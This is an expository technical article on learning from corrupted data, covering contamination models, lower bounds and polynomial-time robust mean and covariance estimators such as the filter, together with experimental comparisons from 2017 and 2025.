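# Learning from corrupted data: polynomial-time defences against outliers and polynomial-time attacks on learners

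## Corrupted training data: who may change what

Learning from corrupted data is the problem, in statistics and machine learning, of drawing sound conclusions from examples when a person or an accident has altered some of them. Robust statistics, its statistical branch, goes back to a 1960 paper in which John Tukey compared estimators on data from a nearly Gaussian distribution (one close to the bell curve). Computer security researchers became interested later. Many machine-learning systems train on data supplied by strangers, who can deliberately submit bad examples to make a system fail.

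The learner is the procedure that turns a training set of examples into an estimate or a prediction rule. An attacker may alter a fraction η of the examples, called the corruption rate. Examples that remain as they came from the true source are inliers, and those the attacker put there are outliers, even if they look ordinary. Often there is no real attacker, and the corruption comes from faulty instruments or mixed-up records. Theorists still assume one because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible alterations also holds against accidental ones.

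### One false measurement

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the mean, μ, of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 from n measurements. The obvious estimate is the sample average, which is about as good as any estimate can be on clean data. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single corrupted measurement can ruin it. Adding t to one measurement moves the average by t/n, and t can be arbitrarily large. With a thousand measurements, one false entry of one million moves the average about a thousand standard deviations away from μ.

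The median behaves quite differently because it depends on the ranks of the measurements, not their sizes. An attacker who can replace ηn of the measurements pushes the median up the most by moving points from below it to above it. The new median is then the value that was at rank (½ + η)n, however far above the new points lie. Near its centre the Gaussian curve has a height of about 0.4, so a slice of probability η is about 2.5η standard deviations wide. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, the attacker can therefore shift the median by roughly 0.025 standard deviations.

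Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of their textbook, prove the full version. For η below 1/3 and a standard deviation of σ, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is not exponentially small),

|median − μ| = O(η + √(log(1/δ)/n)) · σ.

The notation O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but collecting more data does not reduce the first term.

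The median works because a Gaussian is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal. In a skewed distribution they differ, and statisticians instead discard the most extreme points at both ends and average the rest. Some assumption about the inliers is unavoidable, because without one nobody can tell whether a distant point is corrupted or a rare but genuine sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give an example of a family of distributions whose mean is easy to find from clean data but impossible to recover after corruption. In each distribution, only the mean has positive probability as a single value, and that probability is η. The first value to appear twice in clean data is therefore the mean, but an attacker who deletes the repeats removes all information about it.

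### Four models of contamination

The attacker in the last example did damage by deleting data, whereas the false entry of one million was added. Theorists therefore define an attacker by what it can see, add and remove. Four such models recur in the literature.

| Model | Sees | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Nothing of the sample | Outliers from a distribution fixed in advance, about a fraction η of the data | Nothing |
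| Total variation contamination | Nothing of the sample | Up to η of probability, anywhere | Up to η of probability, of the attacker's choice |
| Malicious noise | Earlier examples, no later ones | Any example, wherever a chance event of probability η permits | Nothing by choice |
| Strong contamination, or nasty noise | The whole sample | Up to a fraction η of the data, with any content | Up to a fraction η of the data, of the attacker's choice |

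A spam filter trained on 10,000 labelled messages, with η at 1 per cent, illustrates the differences. In Huber's 1964 model, each message comes from the true source D with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a distribution E that the attacker fixed beforehand, so the learner receives draws from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE. This attacker writes a program that generates fake messages and has no influence once it is running. The genuine messages that arrive are still a fair sample from D.

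The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An attacker in this model may replace the true distribution with any other within distance η, which amounts to moving up to η of the probability elsewhere. Such an attacker could replace one kind of spam with something harmless, so that the spam rarely appears in the filter's training data. Like Huber's attacker, this one is *oblivious*, because it must choose its changes before the sample is drawn, whereas an *adaptive* attacker looks at the sample first.

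Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985 for the study of classification. Messages arrive one at a time, and a biased coin flip gives the attacker permission to overwrite each one with probability η. The attacker can replace it with anything, knowing every earlier message but none of the later ones. An example is someone who has taken over one user account in a hundred, at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats this attacker as one who only adds messages, because the coin flips don't depend on content and so the surviving messages are not a skewed selection. The paper also defines a "strong" malicious attacker, who sees the whole sample and all the coin flips before writing anything but still cannot choose which positions to overwrite.

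The nasty attacker chooses which examples to replace. It reads all 10,000 messages, deletes the hundred whose loss will hurt the learner most, and writes a hundred new ones. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined this model for classification in 2002. Blanc and Valiant (2024) point out in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that statisticians who study estimation call the same model strong contamination. Some versions fix the number of altered examples at ηn, while others let it vary like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. Even the examples that the attacker leaves alone are no longer independent of one another, because the decision to keep each one depended on all the rest.

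Huber's attacker is the weakest of the four and the strong attacker is the most powerful. The remaining two cannot be ranked against each other, since the total variation attacker removes examples without seeing them, whereas the malicious attacker sees some of the sample but cannot choose what to remove. A learner that withstands strong contamination also withstands the other three, up to a small change in η, so most of the defence theorems assume strong contamination. However, Blanc and Valiant proved that seeing the sample helps an attacker little once the learner can draw a larger one, so a more powerful attacker need not do more harm. *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Bahng and Zhang (2026), uses "Huber contamination" as a synonym for strong contamination, but the rest of the literature treats them as two different models.

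### Fast algorithms and bad outcomes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. Polynomial time is the usual formal standard for "feasible", although it is generous enough to include an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps. From here on, "fast" means polynomial-time.

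The information-theoretic limit is the best error that any algorithm can guarantee, however long it runs. For classification, a learner with unlimited time can approach this limit comparatively easily by going through every rule in the class under study and keeping the one that agrees with the most examples. Blanc and colleagues recall that this brute-force search achieves error O(η) against both malicious and nasty attackers, for any class that is learnable from clean data. But it usually takes exponential time, so the open questions concern fast learners.

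A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its *risk* is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the true source, written Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where h is the classifier and c the correct labelling. Because the training set is drawn at random, the risk varies from one training set to the next. *Confidence* is the probability, over that draw, that the learner produces a classifier whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If a learner has 99 per cent confidence of a risk below 5 per cent, about one training set in a hundred yields a classifier with a risk of 5 per cent or more, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

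That one in a hundred is an example of the *initial failure probability*, p, which is how often a chosen bad outcome occurs when nobody attacks. The outcome can be much narrower than high risk. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) also considers the chosen-instance error, the probability that the trained classifier gets one particular input wrong. A spam filter with low risk may still misjudge a particular message from a bank, because one message barely affects an average over all messages.

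All the attackers described so far alter the training data, which is called *poisoning*. In *evasion*, the attacker instead alters the input to a trained model, as when a spammer misspells a few words so that the filter lets a message through. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove theorems about both, but the contamination models cover only poisoning.

### An error that no estimator can avoid

The median of a corrupted Gaussian sample is off by an amount proportional to η. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and the proof uses only two Gaussian distributions.

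Let P and Q be Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and Δ, where Δ is small. Their density curves overlap almost entirely, except for a sliver on the left where P is higher and a sliver on the right where Q is higher. Each sliver has area V, the total variation distance between P and Q, which is about 0.4Δ. The area under the upper outline of the two curves is 1 + V, so dividing the outline's height by 1 + V gives a probability distribution, Y.

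There are two ways to build Y. One can start from P and add Q's sliver, or start from Q and add P's. In symbols, with N₁ for Q's sliver and N₂ for P's, each rescaled to area 1,

(1 − η)P + ηN₁ = Y = (1 − η)Q + ηN₂, where η = V/(1 + V).

Each side is an instance of Huber contamination. An attacker can produce Y from the true source P by drawing outliers from N₁, or from the true source Q by drawing them from N₂. A learner with infinitely many samples could therefore determine Y exactly but not whether the true mean is 0 or Δ. Any estimate it returns is at least Δ/2 away from one of the two. For small η, Δ is about 2.5η, so the unavoidable error is about 1.25η. Theorists write this as Ω(η), meaning "at least a constant multiple of η". Diakonikolas and Kane stress in their 2019 survey that this bound holds in any number of dimensions and even in Huber's model, where the attacker is weakest.

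The total variation attacker can also remove examples. The plain average of P and Q lies at distance V/2 from each, so V can be as large as 2η, and the unavoidable error doubles to about 2.5η. This is also the furthest that such an attacker can push the median. Huber's attacker can shift the median by at most about 1.25η, which again equals the unavoidable error. In one dimension, then, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median against either attacker when the sample is large. The same two thresholds appear in classification. For learners that do not randomise their answers, and under mild conditions on the class of rules, Blanc and colleagues give the best achievable error as η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. These are the largest values of V at which Huber's attacker and the total variation attacker, respectively, can make the two Gaussians indistinguishable.

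Setting η to ½ in either formula gives 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. An attacker who controls half the data can therefore make any source look like any other, and estimation theory almost always assumes η < ½.

The limit gets worse under weaker assumptions about the inliers. Bahng and Zhang give an example with two sources. One always yields 0. The other yields 1/√η with probability η and 0 otherwise, so its mean is √η and its variance is below 1. An attacker can make the first source look exactly like the second by adding a share η of outliers at 1/√η. A statistician who knows only that the variance is at most 1 therefore cannot avoid an error of √η/2. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent that is 0.05, about four times the figure for Gaussians under the same attacker. Sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's but whose shape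 is otherwise unknown, lie between these cases, with a limit of the order η√log(1/η).

### Two kinds of theorem

Research on both fast defences and fast attacks is recent. In April 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart released *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published related results the same year. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) surveys the work that followed. Research on attacks began in 2017 with a paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody. Diochnos joined them for a sequel in 2018, and the most relevant theorem on fast poisoning attackers dates from November of that year.

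The theorems of the two programmes have different logical forms.

- **Defence:** there is a fast learner such that, for every attacker, the error is small.
- **Attack:** for every learner, there is a fast attacker who causes a given failure.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) gives a typical defence theorem. The inliers come from a sub-Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and the attacker is the strong one. Given about d/η² points, up to logarithmic factors, a fast algorithm that filters out suspicious points estimates the true mean to within O(η√log(1/η)) with probability at least 9/10. This error is the best possible for the class, up to a constant. The paper places "no computational restrictions on the adversary". Bahng and Zhang also describe the attacker as computationally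 unbounded, and add that it knows the algorithm the learner will run.

Defence and attack theorems require different parties to be fast. In a defence theorem, the learner must be fast, because a defence that takes 10³⁰ steps is useless. The attacker gets unlimited computing power, so that the guarantee covers every attacker. In an attack theorem, the attacker must be fast, because an attack that nobody could carry out would be no threat. The attack should work against every learner, though with some restrictions. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's poisoning theorem covers only deterministic learners that run in polynomial time, because the attacker works by running the learner repeatedly.

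The two kinds of theorem are compatible because they concern different failures. The defence theorem above bounds the distance between an estimate and a true mean, whereas Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack takes a bad outcome that already happens occasionally without any attack and makes it happen almost every time. If the failure in the attack theorem were a large error, under the same rules about what the attacker may change, one of the two theorems would have to be false. This is because denying a defence theorem means claiming that for every fast learner some attacker, fast or slow, makes the error large, and an attack theorem has the same form, with the added condition that the attacker is fast.

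## How a polynomial-time algorithm finds a mean despite outliers

The median works well in one dimension, but in most data sets each example is a vector, a list of d numbers. The mean is then a point in d-dimensional space, and the error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from that point.

Before 2016, every known estimator for this problem either took exponential time or had a worst-case error that grew as a power of d. Diakonikolas and colleagues quote Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust methods then available seemed unusable for regression on even "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". In 2016, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* gave the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not depend on d, even under strong contamination. In the same year, *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, by Lai, Rao and Vempala, gave one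 whose error grows only with √log d.

### Why the older methods fail

Suppose the inliers come from a Gaussian in 400 dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and 5 per cent of the data are outliers. The squared length of an inlier is a sum of 400 squares that each average 1, so its length is close to √400 = 20. Nearly all inliers have lengths between 18 and 22. The attacker puts every outlier at the point (1, 1, …, 1), whose length is exactly 20. Its coordinates are unremarkable too, since about a third of an inlier's coordinates exceed 1 in absolute value. To evade a check for duplicates, the attacker can scatter the outliers a little without changing the figures below by much.

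The sample mean moves by 0.05 in each coordinate. Four hundred such shifts combine into an error of 0.05 × √400 = 1.0.

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, does worse here than the sample mean. With 5 per cent of the points on one side, each of the 400 medians moves by about 0.066, so the total error is 0.066 × √400, or about 1.3. A median limits the influence of very distant values, but no outlier here is distant in any single coordinate. The total error is large because all 400 medians err in the same direction, even though each is nearly as good as a one-dimensional estimate can be.

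The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. At the true mean, the inliers' pulls on this point cancel out, while the outliers all pull the same way. Moving the point a short distance s towards the outliers makes each inlier pull back by only about s/20 on average, because the inliers are 20 away. The pulls balance when 0.95 × s/20 = 0.05, so the error is about 1.05. In general, as Diakonikolas and Kane note, both medians can have an error proportional to η√d.

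Discarding distant points does not solve the problem either. Algorithms do start by removing obvious outliers, such as a point 200 away from everything else. But any cut-off that removes points at distance 20 also removes about half the inliers, and outliers at that distance are enough to cause an error of η√d.

John Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median. The depth of a candidate centre is the smallest share of data points that lie beyond it in any direction, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error is O(η) in any number of dimensions, which is the best possible order, because it is close to the one-dimensional median in every direction and not just along the 400 axes. But computing it is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a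 more direct search, which takes one-dimensional medians along a grid of directions fine enough to represent them all, then looks for a point consistent with every median. This is also impractical, because the grid needs on the order of 2ᵈ directions in d dimensions, or about 10¹²⁰ when d is 400.

### How outliers affect the variance

In the example, a statistician who knew that the outliers lay in the direction (1, 1, …, 1) could project the data onto that line, take the median there and be wrong by only 0.066. So finding the direction would be enough. The statistician also doesn't need to find every outlier, because only outliers that push the mean the same way do much damage. If the attacker scatters outliers at distance 20 in random directions, nobody can tell them from inliers, but their effects on the mean largely cancel.

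Such outliers leave a trace in the variance. Suppose they make up a share η of the data and move the mean by δ in some direction. Then their average displacement in that direction must be δ/η, since a small group can move an average a long way only by being far out. The average of their squared displacements is at least the square of that average, (δ/η)². Their contribution to the variance in that direction is therefore at least

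η × (δ/η)² = δ²/η.

In the example, δ is 1.0 and η is 0.05, so δ²/η is 20. The variance along (1, 1, …, 1) is indeed about 20, but it is about 1 in every perpendicular direction.

A fast algorithm can find this direction from the covariance matrix, a d × d table that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The matrix determines the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance, and the matching eigenvalue is that variance. Standard software computes both in roughly d³ steps, or 64 million for d = 400, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The computation covers all directions at once because the variance is a simple quadratic function of the direction. The Tukey median is much harder to find because the median does not depend on the direction in this simple way.

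### Stability

To turn this idea into a theorem, one must say what clean data look like, including clean data from which an attacker has deleted some points. Write v for a direction (a vector of length 1) and v·(x − μ) for the signed distance of a point x from the true mean μ in that direction. Diakonikolas and Kane call a clean sample S (η, δ)-stable if, for every direction v and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1 − η of S,

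- |average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ, and
- |average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/η.

This condition requires that, after any small fraction of the points is removed, the mean is still within δ of the true mean and the variance is still within δ²/η of 1, in every direction. Because the condition covers all such subsets, it holds even if a strong attacker reads the sample before deciding what to delete.

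For Gaussian data, one can calculate δ directly. An attacker shifts the mean most by deleting the top 5 per cent of the points in some direction, which moves the mean of the rest by about 0.11. Deleting the most extreme 2.5 per cent from each end shrinks the variance most, lowering it from 1 to about 0.76. Both inequalities then hold with δ = 0.11, so a very large Gaussian sample is (0.05, 0.11)-stable.

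For general η, δ is of the order η√log(1/η). In any direction, a sub-Gaussian distribution puts at most about e^(−t²/2) of its probability beyond distance t from the mean. The outermost fraction η therefore begins near t = √(2 log(1/η)), and deleting it moves the mean by roughly η times that distance. With a sample of about d/η² points, these estimates hold in all directions at once with high probability.

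### The certificate lemma

Stability leads to a test that a learner can run on corrupted data. Let T be the corrupted sample, made from an (η, δ)-stable sample, and suppose the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ. Then the mean of T is within

O(δ + √(ηλ))

of the true mean. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this lemma, or some variant of it, is central to every known fast algorithm for the problem.

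The proof takes only a few lines. Split T into the surviving inliers, a share 1 − η, and the outliers, a share η. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups, and let v be the direction from one to the other. The variance of a mixture of two groups is the average variance within the groups plus a term for the gap between them, so

variance of T along v = (1 − η) × (inlier variance) + η × (outlier variance) + η(1 − η)D².

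The left side is at most 1 + λ. On the right, the second stability inequality keeps the inlier variance above 1 − O(δ²/η), and the outlier variance cannot be negative. What remains gives an upper bound on the gap:

ηD² ≤ O(λ + δ²/η), and hence D ≤ O(√(λ/η) + δ/η).

The mean of T lies a fraction η of the way from the inliers' mean to the outliers' mean, so it is ηD from the inliers' mean. The inliers' mean is within δ of the true mean by the first stability inequality. The mean of T is therefore within δ + ηD = O(δ + √(ηλ)) of the true mean, as claimed.

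In the 400-dimensional example, λ is about 19 and √(0.05 × 19) is about 0.97, close to the actual error of 1.0. The bound is useful because the learner can calculate the largest eigenvalue without knowing which points are outliers. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, the sample mean is a good estimate, whatever the attacker did. If it is large, the learner has to find a large subset of T for which the eigenvalue is small. The surviving inliers are always one such subset, but trying all subsets takes exponential time. The 2016 paper gives two fast ways to find a suitable subset.

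### The filter

The first of these, the filter, removes points in rounds.

1. Discard points that are absurdly far from most of the others.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, then the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold slightly above 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project all points onto v. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than the inliers' tails could supply, remove every point beyond it, and go back to step 2.

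Suppose the sample in the example has d/η² = 160,000 points. The top eigenvector is (1, 1, …, 1), rescaled to length 1. The inliers form a bell curve around 0 along this direction, and the outliers sit at 20. A cut-off at 6 removes all 8,000 outliers and, almost certainly, no inliers. In the next round the largest eigenvalue is about 1.1, which is normal for clean data in a sample of this size, so the algorithm stops. The error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.05, which is all ordinary sampling error.

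An attacker can make the filter's task harder by adding decoys. Suppose 2 per cent of the data are outliers at distance 20 along the first axis, half on each side, and another 3 per cent lie together at distance 10 in a perpendicular direction. The first group does not move the mean, but it raises the variance along its axis to about 9. The second group moves the mean by 0.3 but raises the variance in its direction to only about 4. The top eigenvector therefore points along the first axis, where there is no shift to correct. This is why the filter removes points and starts again instead of correcting the estimate along that direction. The first round removes the decoys, and the second finds the group that shifts the mean.

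For this to work in general, step 4 must always find a suitable cut-off, and it must not remove too many inliers. Suppose the variance along v is 1 + λ, with λ well above the δ²/η that stability allows. The inliers contribute only about 1, so the outliers must contribute much of λ. If the share of points beyond every distance t were within a small multiple of the Gaussian allowance, e^(−t²/2), then outliers within about √log(1/η) of the centre would add at most η log(1/η) to the variance, because there are so few of them, and those farther out would add even less. Together they would add too little to account for λ, so at some distance the share of points beyond it must be several times the allowance. The algorithm finds such a distance by sorting the projections and checking each in turn.

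Since the inliers stay within their allowance, they make up fewer than a third of the points removed there. The filter therefore removes at least two outliers for each inlier, so it removes at most ηn/2 inliers in total, a loss that a stable sample tolerates. Each round removes at least one point and computes one eigenvector, so the algorithm finishes within n rounds and runs in polynomial time.

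Allowing some inliers to be removed is important. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio had already used the top eigenvector to remove outliers in a classification problem with malicious noise. Their removal step was designed to discard only outliers, and Diakonikolas and Kane say this restriction is why its error grows logarithmically with dimension.

The argument needs a limit on the inliers' tails. If the learner knows only that the inliers' variance is at most σ² in every direction, some inliers may lie very far out, and there is no allowance to compare with. The filter then scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along v, sets all but the ηn highest scores to zero, and randomly removes points, each with probability proportional to its score. When the variance along v is too large, the outliers account for at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes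 at least as many outliers as inliers.

The damage at any point is the number of inliers lost so far plus the number of outliers still present. This total starts at 2ηn, does not rise on average, and cannot fall below zero, so the chance that it ever exceeds 6ηn is at most one third. Diakonikolas and Kane recommend a version that draws one random threshold per round and removes every point with a score above it. They report that on real data it usually finishes in a few rounds.

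### Outliers in the tail

A more careful attacker places the outliers closer to the true mean. Outliers at distance r along one direction shift the mean by ηr and add about ηr² to the variance. Halving r therefore halves the shift but cuts the added variance, which is the evidence of the attack, to a quarter.

In the same 400-dimensional Gaussian, an attacker who places the 5 per cent of outliers at a distance of 2.4 from the true mean along some direction shifts the mean by 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.12. Under strong contamination, the attacker can also choose which inliers to replace, and can best hide the shift by replacing the most extreme 5 per cent in that direction, half from each end. This lowers the variance of the remaining inliers along that direction to 0.76, and the outliers bring the overall variance back to almost 1.0. The covariance matrix then looks clean, although the mean is off by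 0.12.

A tail test would not remove these points either. The sub-Gaussian limit allows a share e^(−t²/2) of the points to lie at distance t or more. At t = 2.4 that share is 5.6 per cent, so a group of 5 per cent passes. The largest distance at which a share η of the points can pass is √(2 log(1/η)), which is 2.45 for η = 0.05. Multiplying this distance by η gives the amount such a group can shift the estimated mean, which is where the √log(1/η) in the error bound comes from.

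This is the limit given earlier for sub-Gaussian inliers, and no estimator can beat it, because the source itself might have a bump at that distance. If the inliers are exactly Gaussian, an estimator with unlimited time can reach error O(η). Whether a fast algorithm can do the same under strong contamination is a separate question.

### The guarantees

Substituting the stability estimates into the certificate lemma gives the error for each class of inliers. The filter stops once λ is of order δ²/η, at which point √(ηλ) is of order δ, so the final error is O(δ). The table is based on results that Diakonikolas and Kane collect, and it omits constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors in the sample size.

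| Assumption about the inliers | Points needed | Error | Points for d = 400, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | d/η² | O(η√log(1/η)) | 160,000 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | d/η^(3/2) | O(η^(3/4)) | 36,000 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | d/η | O(σ√η) | 8,000 |

Fourth moments are averages of the fourth powers of the distances, and a bound on them limits how heavy the tails can be. The error in each row matches the information-theoretic limit up to a constant. The dimension d affects only the number of points needed, which must grow in proportion to d even without an attacker.

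Even a strong attacker can therefore damage the estimate only up to a fixed limit, which does not grow with the dimension. The assumptions concern only the inliers, but the filter for sub-Gaussian data needs to know the inliers' covariance in advance so that it can rescale the variance to 1 in every direction.

### The convex program

The second method in the 2016 paper assigns weights to points instead of removing them. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − η)n), so at least (1 − η)n points must have positive weight. The algorithm searches for a weighting under which the variance around the true mean is close to 1 in every direction. The weighted mean is then a good estimate, by the same argument as in the certificate lemma.

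The weightings that meet this condition form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them also meets it. Polynomial-time methods can find a point in a convex set if some routine can take any candidate outside the set and return a flat boundary separating it from the set. This approach seems circular here, because the set is defined using the true mean, which the learner is trying to find.

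The paper solves this with a routine that does not need the true mean. Given a weighting, it computes the weighted mean and the top eigenvector v of the weighted covariance matrix. If the eigenvalue is small, the weighting is good enough. If it equals 1 + λ with λ large, the routine scores each point by its squared distance from the weighted mean along v. The weighted average of these scores is 1 + λ. Under the ideal weighting, which is uniform over the surviving inliers, their average would be at most 1 + O(δ²/η + ηλ), which is well below 1 + λ. The term ηλ covers the error in the weighted mean. Requiring the average of these scores to be lower than it is now therefore excludes the current weighting but keeps the ideal one.

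In the 400-dimensional example, the search might start from equal weights. The weighted mean then lies at 1 along v, so each outlier has a score of 19² = 361 and the inliers average 2. The overall average score is 20, but it would be 2 under the ideal weighting. Every weighting that satisfies the new rule gives the outliers less than their current 5 per cent of the total weight.

The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for convex problems, applies such cuts repeatedly. It keeps a region that contains the ideal weighting, tests the region's centre, discards the part on the wrong side of the cut and continues with a smaller region. It needs a polynomial number of cuts but is slow in practice. In 2016 the convex program needed fewer samples than the filter, but Diakonikolas and colleagues removed that advantage the following year with a better analysis of the filter. According to an introduction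 to the founding paper in Communications of the ACM, later researchers have mostly used filtering.

### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues dealt with decoys differently. Their algorithm first removes or down-weights distant points, which limits the total variance over all directions. Only a few directions can then have a large excess variance, so the variance must be close to normal along the half of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The sample mean is accurate in the space those eigenvectors span, for the same reason as in the certificate lemma. The algorithm keeps that part of the estimate and repeats the procedure on the other half of the space. After about log₂ d halvings (nine for d = 400), one dimension is left, and the algorithm uses the median there.

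Each halving contributes an error of order η. These errors lie in perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add, and the total error is O(η√log d) for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. For other Gaussians the bound weakens to O(√(η log d)) times the largest standard deviation in any direction. The dependence on dimension is a theoretical flaw, but it is mild in practice. At d = 400, the factor √log d is about 2.4, while the √d of the older methods is 20. Lai and colleagues also proved bounds for any distribution with bounded fourth moments, a wider class than the first version of the rival paper covered.

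### Estimating the covariance

Both founding papers also estimate the covariance matrix, which is useful in its own right and removes the need to know the covariance before estimating the mean. They treat this as another case of mean estimation. For inliers with mean zero, the covariance matrix is the average of the d × d table of all products of pairs of a point's coordinates. Each data point thus becomes a vector with d² entries, and the task is to find the mean of these vectors.

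To apply a filter, the algorithm needs to know how much the longer vectors should vary. Their variance depends on fourth moments, which are averages of products of four coordinates. For a general distribution these could be almost anything, but for a Gaussian the covariance matrix determines them. The algorithm can therefore use its current covariance estimate to calculate what the fourth moments should be. It then looks for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies more than it should and removes the points responsible. If the mean is also unknown, the algorithm first pairs up the points and subtracts one point in each pair from the other, which cancels the mean but doubles the corruption rate.

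The resulting estimate has an error of O(η log(1/η)), measured relative to the true variance in each direction. It needs about d²/η² points, which is 64 million for d = 400 and η = 0.05. The number is this large partly because the error measure is strict and adds up discrepancies over all d² entries of the covariance matrix. If the variance in each direction only has to be right to within 10 per cent, about d points suffice in principle for small constant η, but earlier fast algorithms used about ηd². Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) reduced this to roughly η²d² + d, apart from factors of d to an arbitrarily small power, in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*. The reduction is largest when the corruption rate is low. At η = 1/√d, or 5 per cent in 400 dimensions, the number of points needed is close to the number needed with clean data.

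### Tests in 2017

Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of these methods in 2017. For the mean, they set η to 0.1, varied d from 100 to 400, and generated 10d/η² points, so the largest samples had 400,000 points. The inliers were Gaussian, and the outliers came from a mixture of two distributions, one of which had a couple of large coordinates. They measured how much each method's error exceeded that of the mean of the inliers alone, which is roughly what a learner could achieve if it knew which points were outliers.

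They compared the filter with the sample mean, simple pruning of distant points, the geometric median, the method of Lai and colleagues, and RANSAC, which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit. The errors of the sample mean, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. The method of Lai and colleagues did far better, and the filter's excess error was almost zero.

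The covariance experiments used η = 0.05 and d from 10 to 100; at higher dimensions, the fourth-moment tables filled the computer's memory. The filter's excess error was around 0.0001 at the larger dimensions tested, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues. At d = 100 the filter used only 20,000 points, while the theorem's d²/η² is four million, so the guarantee is evidently pessimistic for such data.

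The program in these tests differed slightly from the algorithm in the theorems. A direct implementation had removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. The tested program therefore measured distances from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted its tail limit until it discarded between η/2 and 3η/2 of the data. This adjustment requires knowing η, which a real user would have to guess.

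The best-known test used genetic data. In 2008 Novembre and colleagues analysed the genes of 1,387 Europeans and plotted each person along the two directions of greatest variance. The plot resembled a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together. Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers to a 20-dimensional version of the data and tried to recover the map. The outliers ruined the ordinary plot, and pruning did not restore it. The filter largely restored the map, while the method of Lai and colleagues produced a somewhat more skewed one. This test has no true answer to compare against, so the ranking depends on how the plots look.

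The filter also removed genuine people from the map, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data set came from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers among mostly Western Europeans. The theorems allow this because losing a small share of inliers barely moves the mean. But a method that uses only the geometry of the points cannot distinguish a small minority from an attack, so the filter would have deleted the relevant data for someone studying Turkey.

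### A comparison from 2025

The 2017 tests used about a thousand points per dimension. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested data with about as many dimensions as points, or more. Its basic test used 500 points in 500 dimensions, where the theorem would require roughly 50,000 points. Ten per cent of the points were outliers, tightly clustered at distance √d from the mean, much as in the 400-dimensional example above.

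The sample mean had an error of 2.47, while the original filter had an error of 13.49 because its stopping threshold was too low. The 2017 program stops when the largest eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3η log(1/η), which is 1.69 for η = 0.1. But when the number of dimensions d equals the number of points n, chance alone raises the largest eigenvalue of clean data to about 4. The program therefore kept deleting points until hardly any were left. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with one that allows for chance, approximately (1 + √(d/n))². The error dropped to 1.07, about the same as for the mean of the inliers alone. So the filter can work with far less data than the theorem requires if its threshold is adjusted for the sample size.

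The results on real data were less favourable. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for farmland and 400 that use it for an area of study. Four language models turned each occurrence of the word into an embedding, a vector of 384 to 768 numbers that represents its meaning in context. Anderson and Phillips then replaced some of the farmland embeddings with area-of-study embeddings and tried to estimate the farmland mean. Even with the corrected threshold, the filter failed badly on all four models. It also did worse than the sample mean when there were no outliers.

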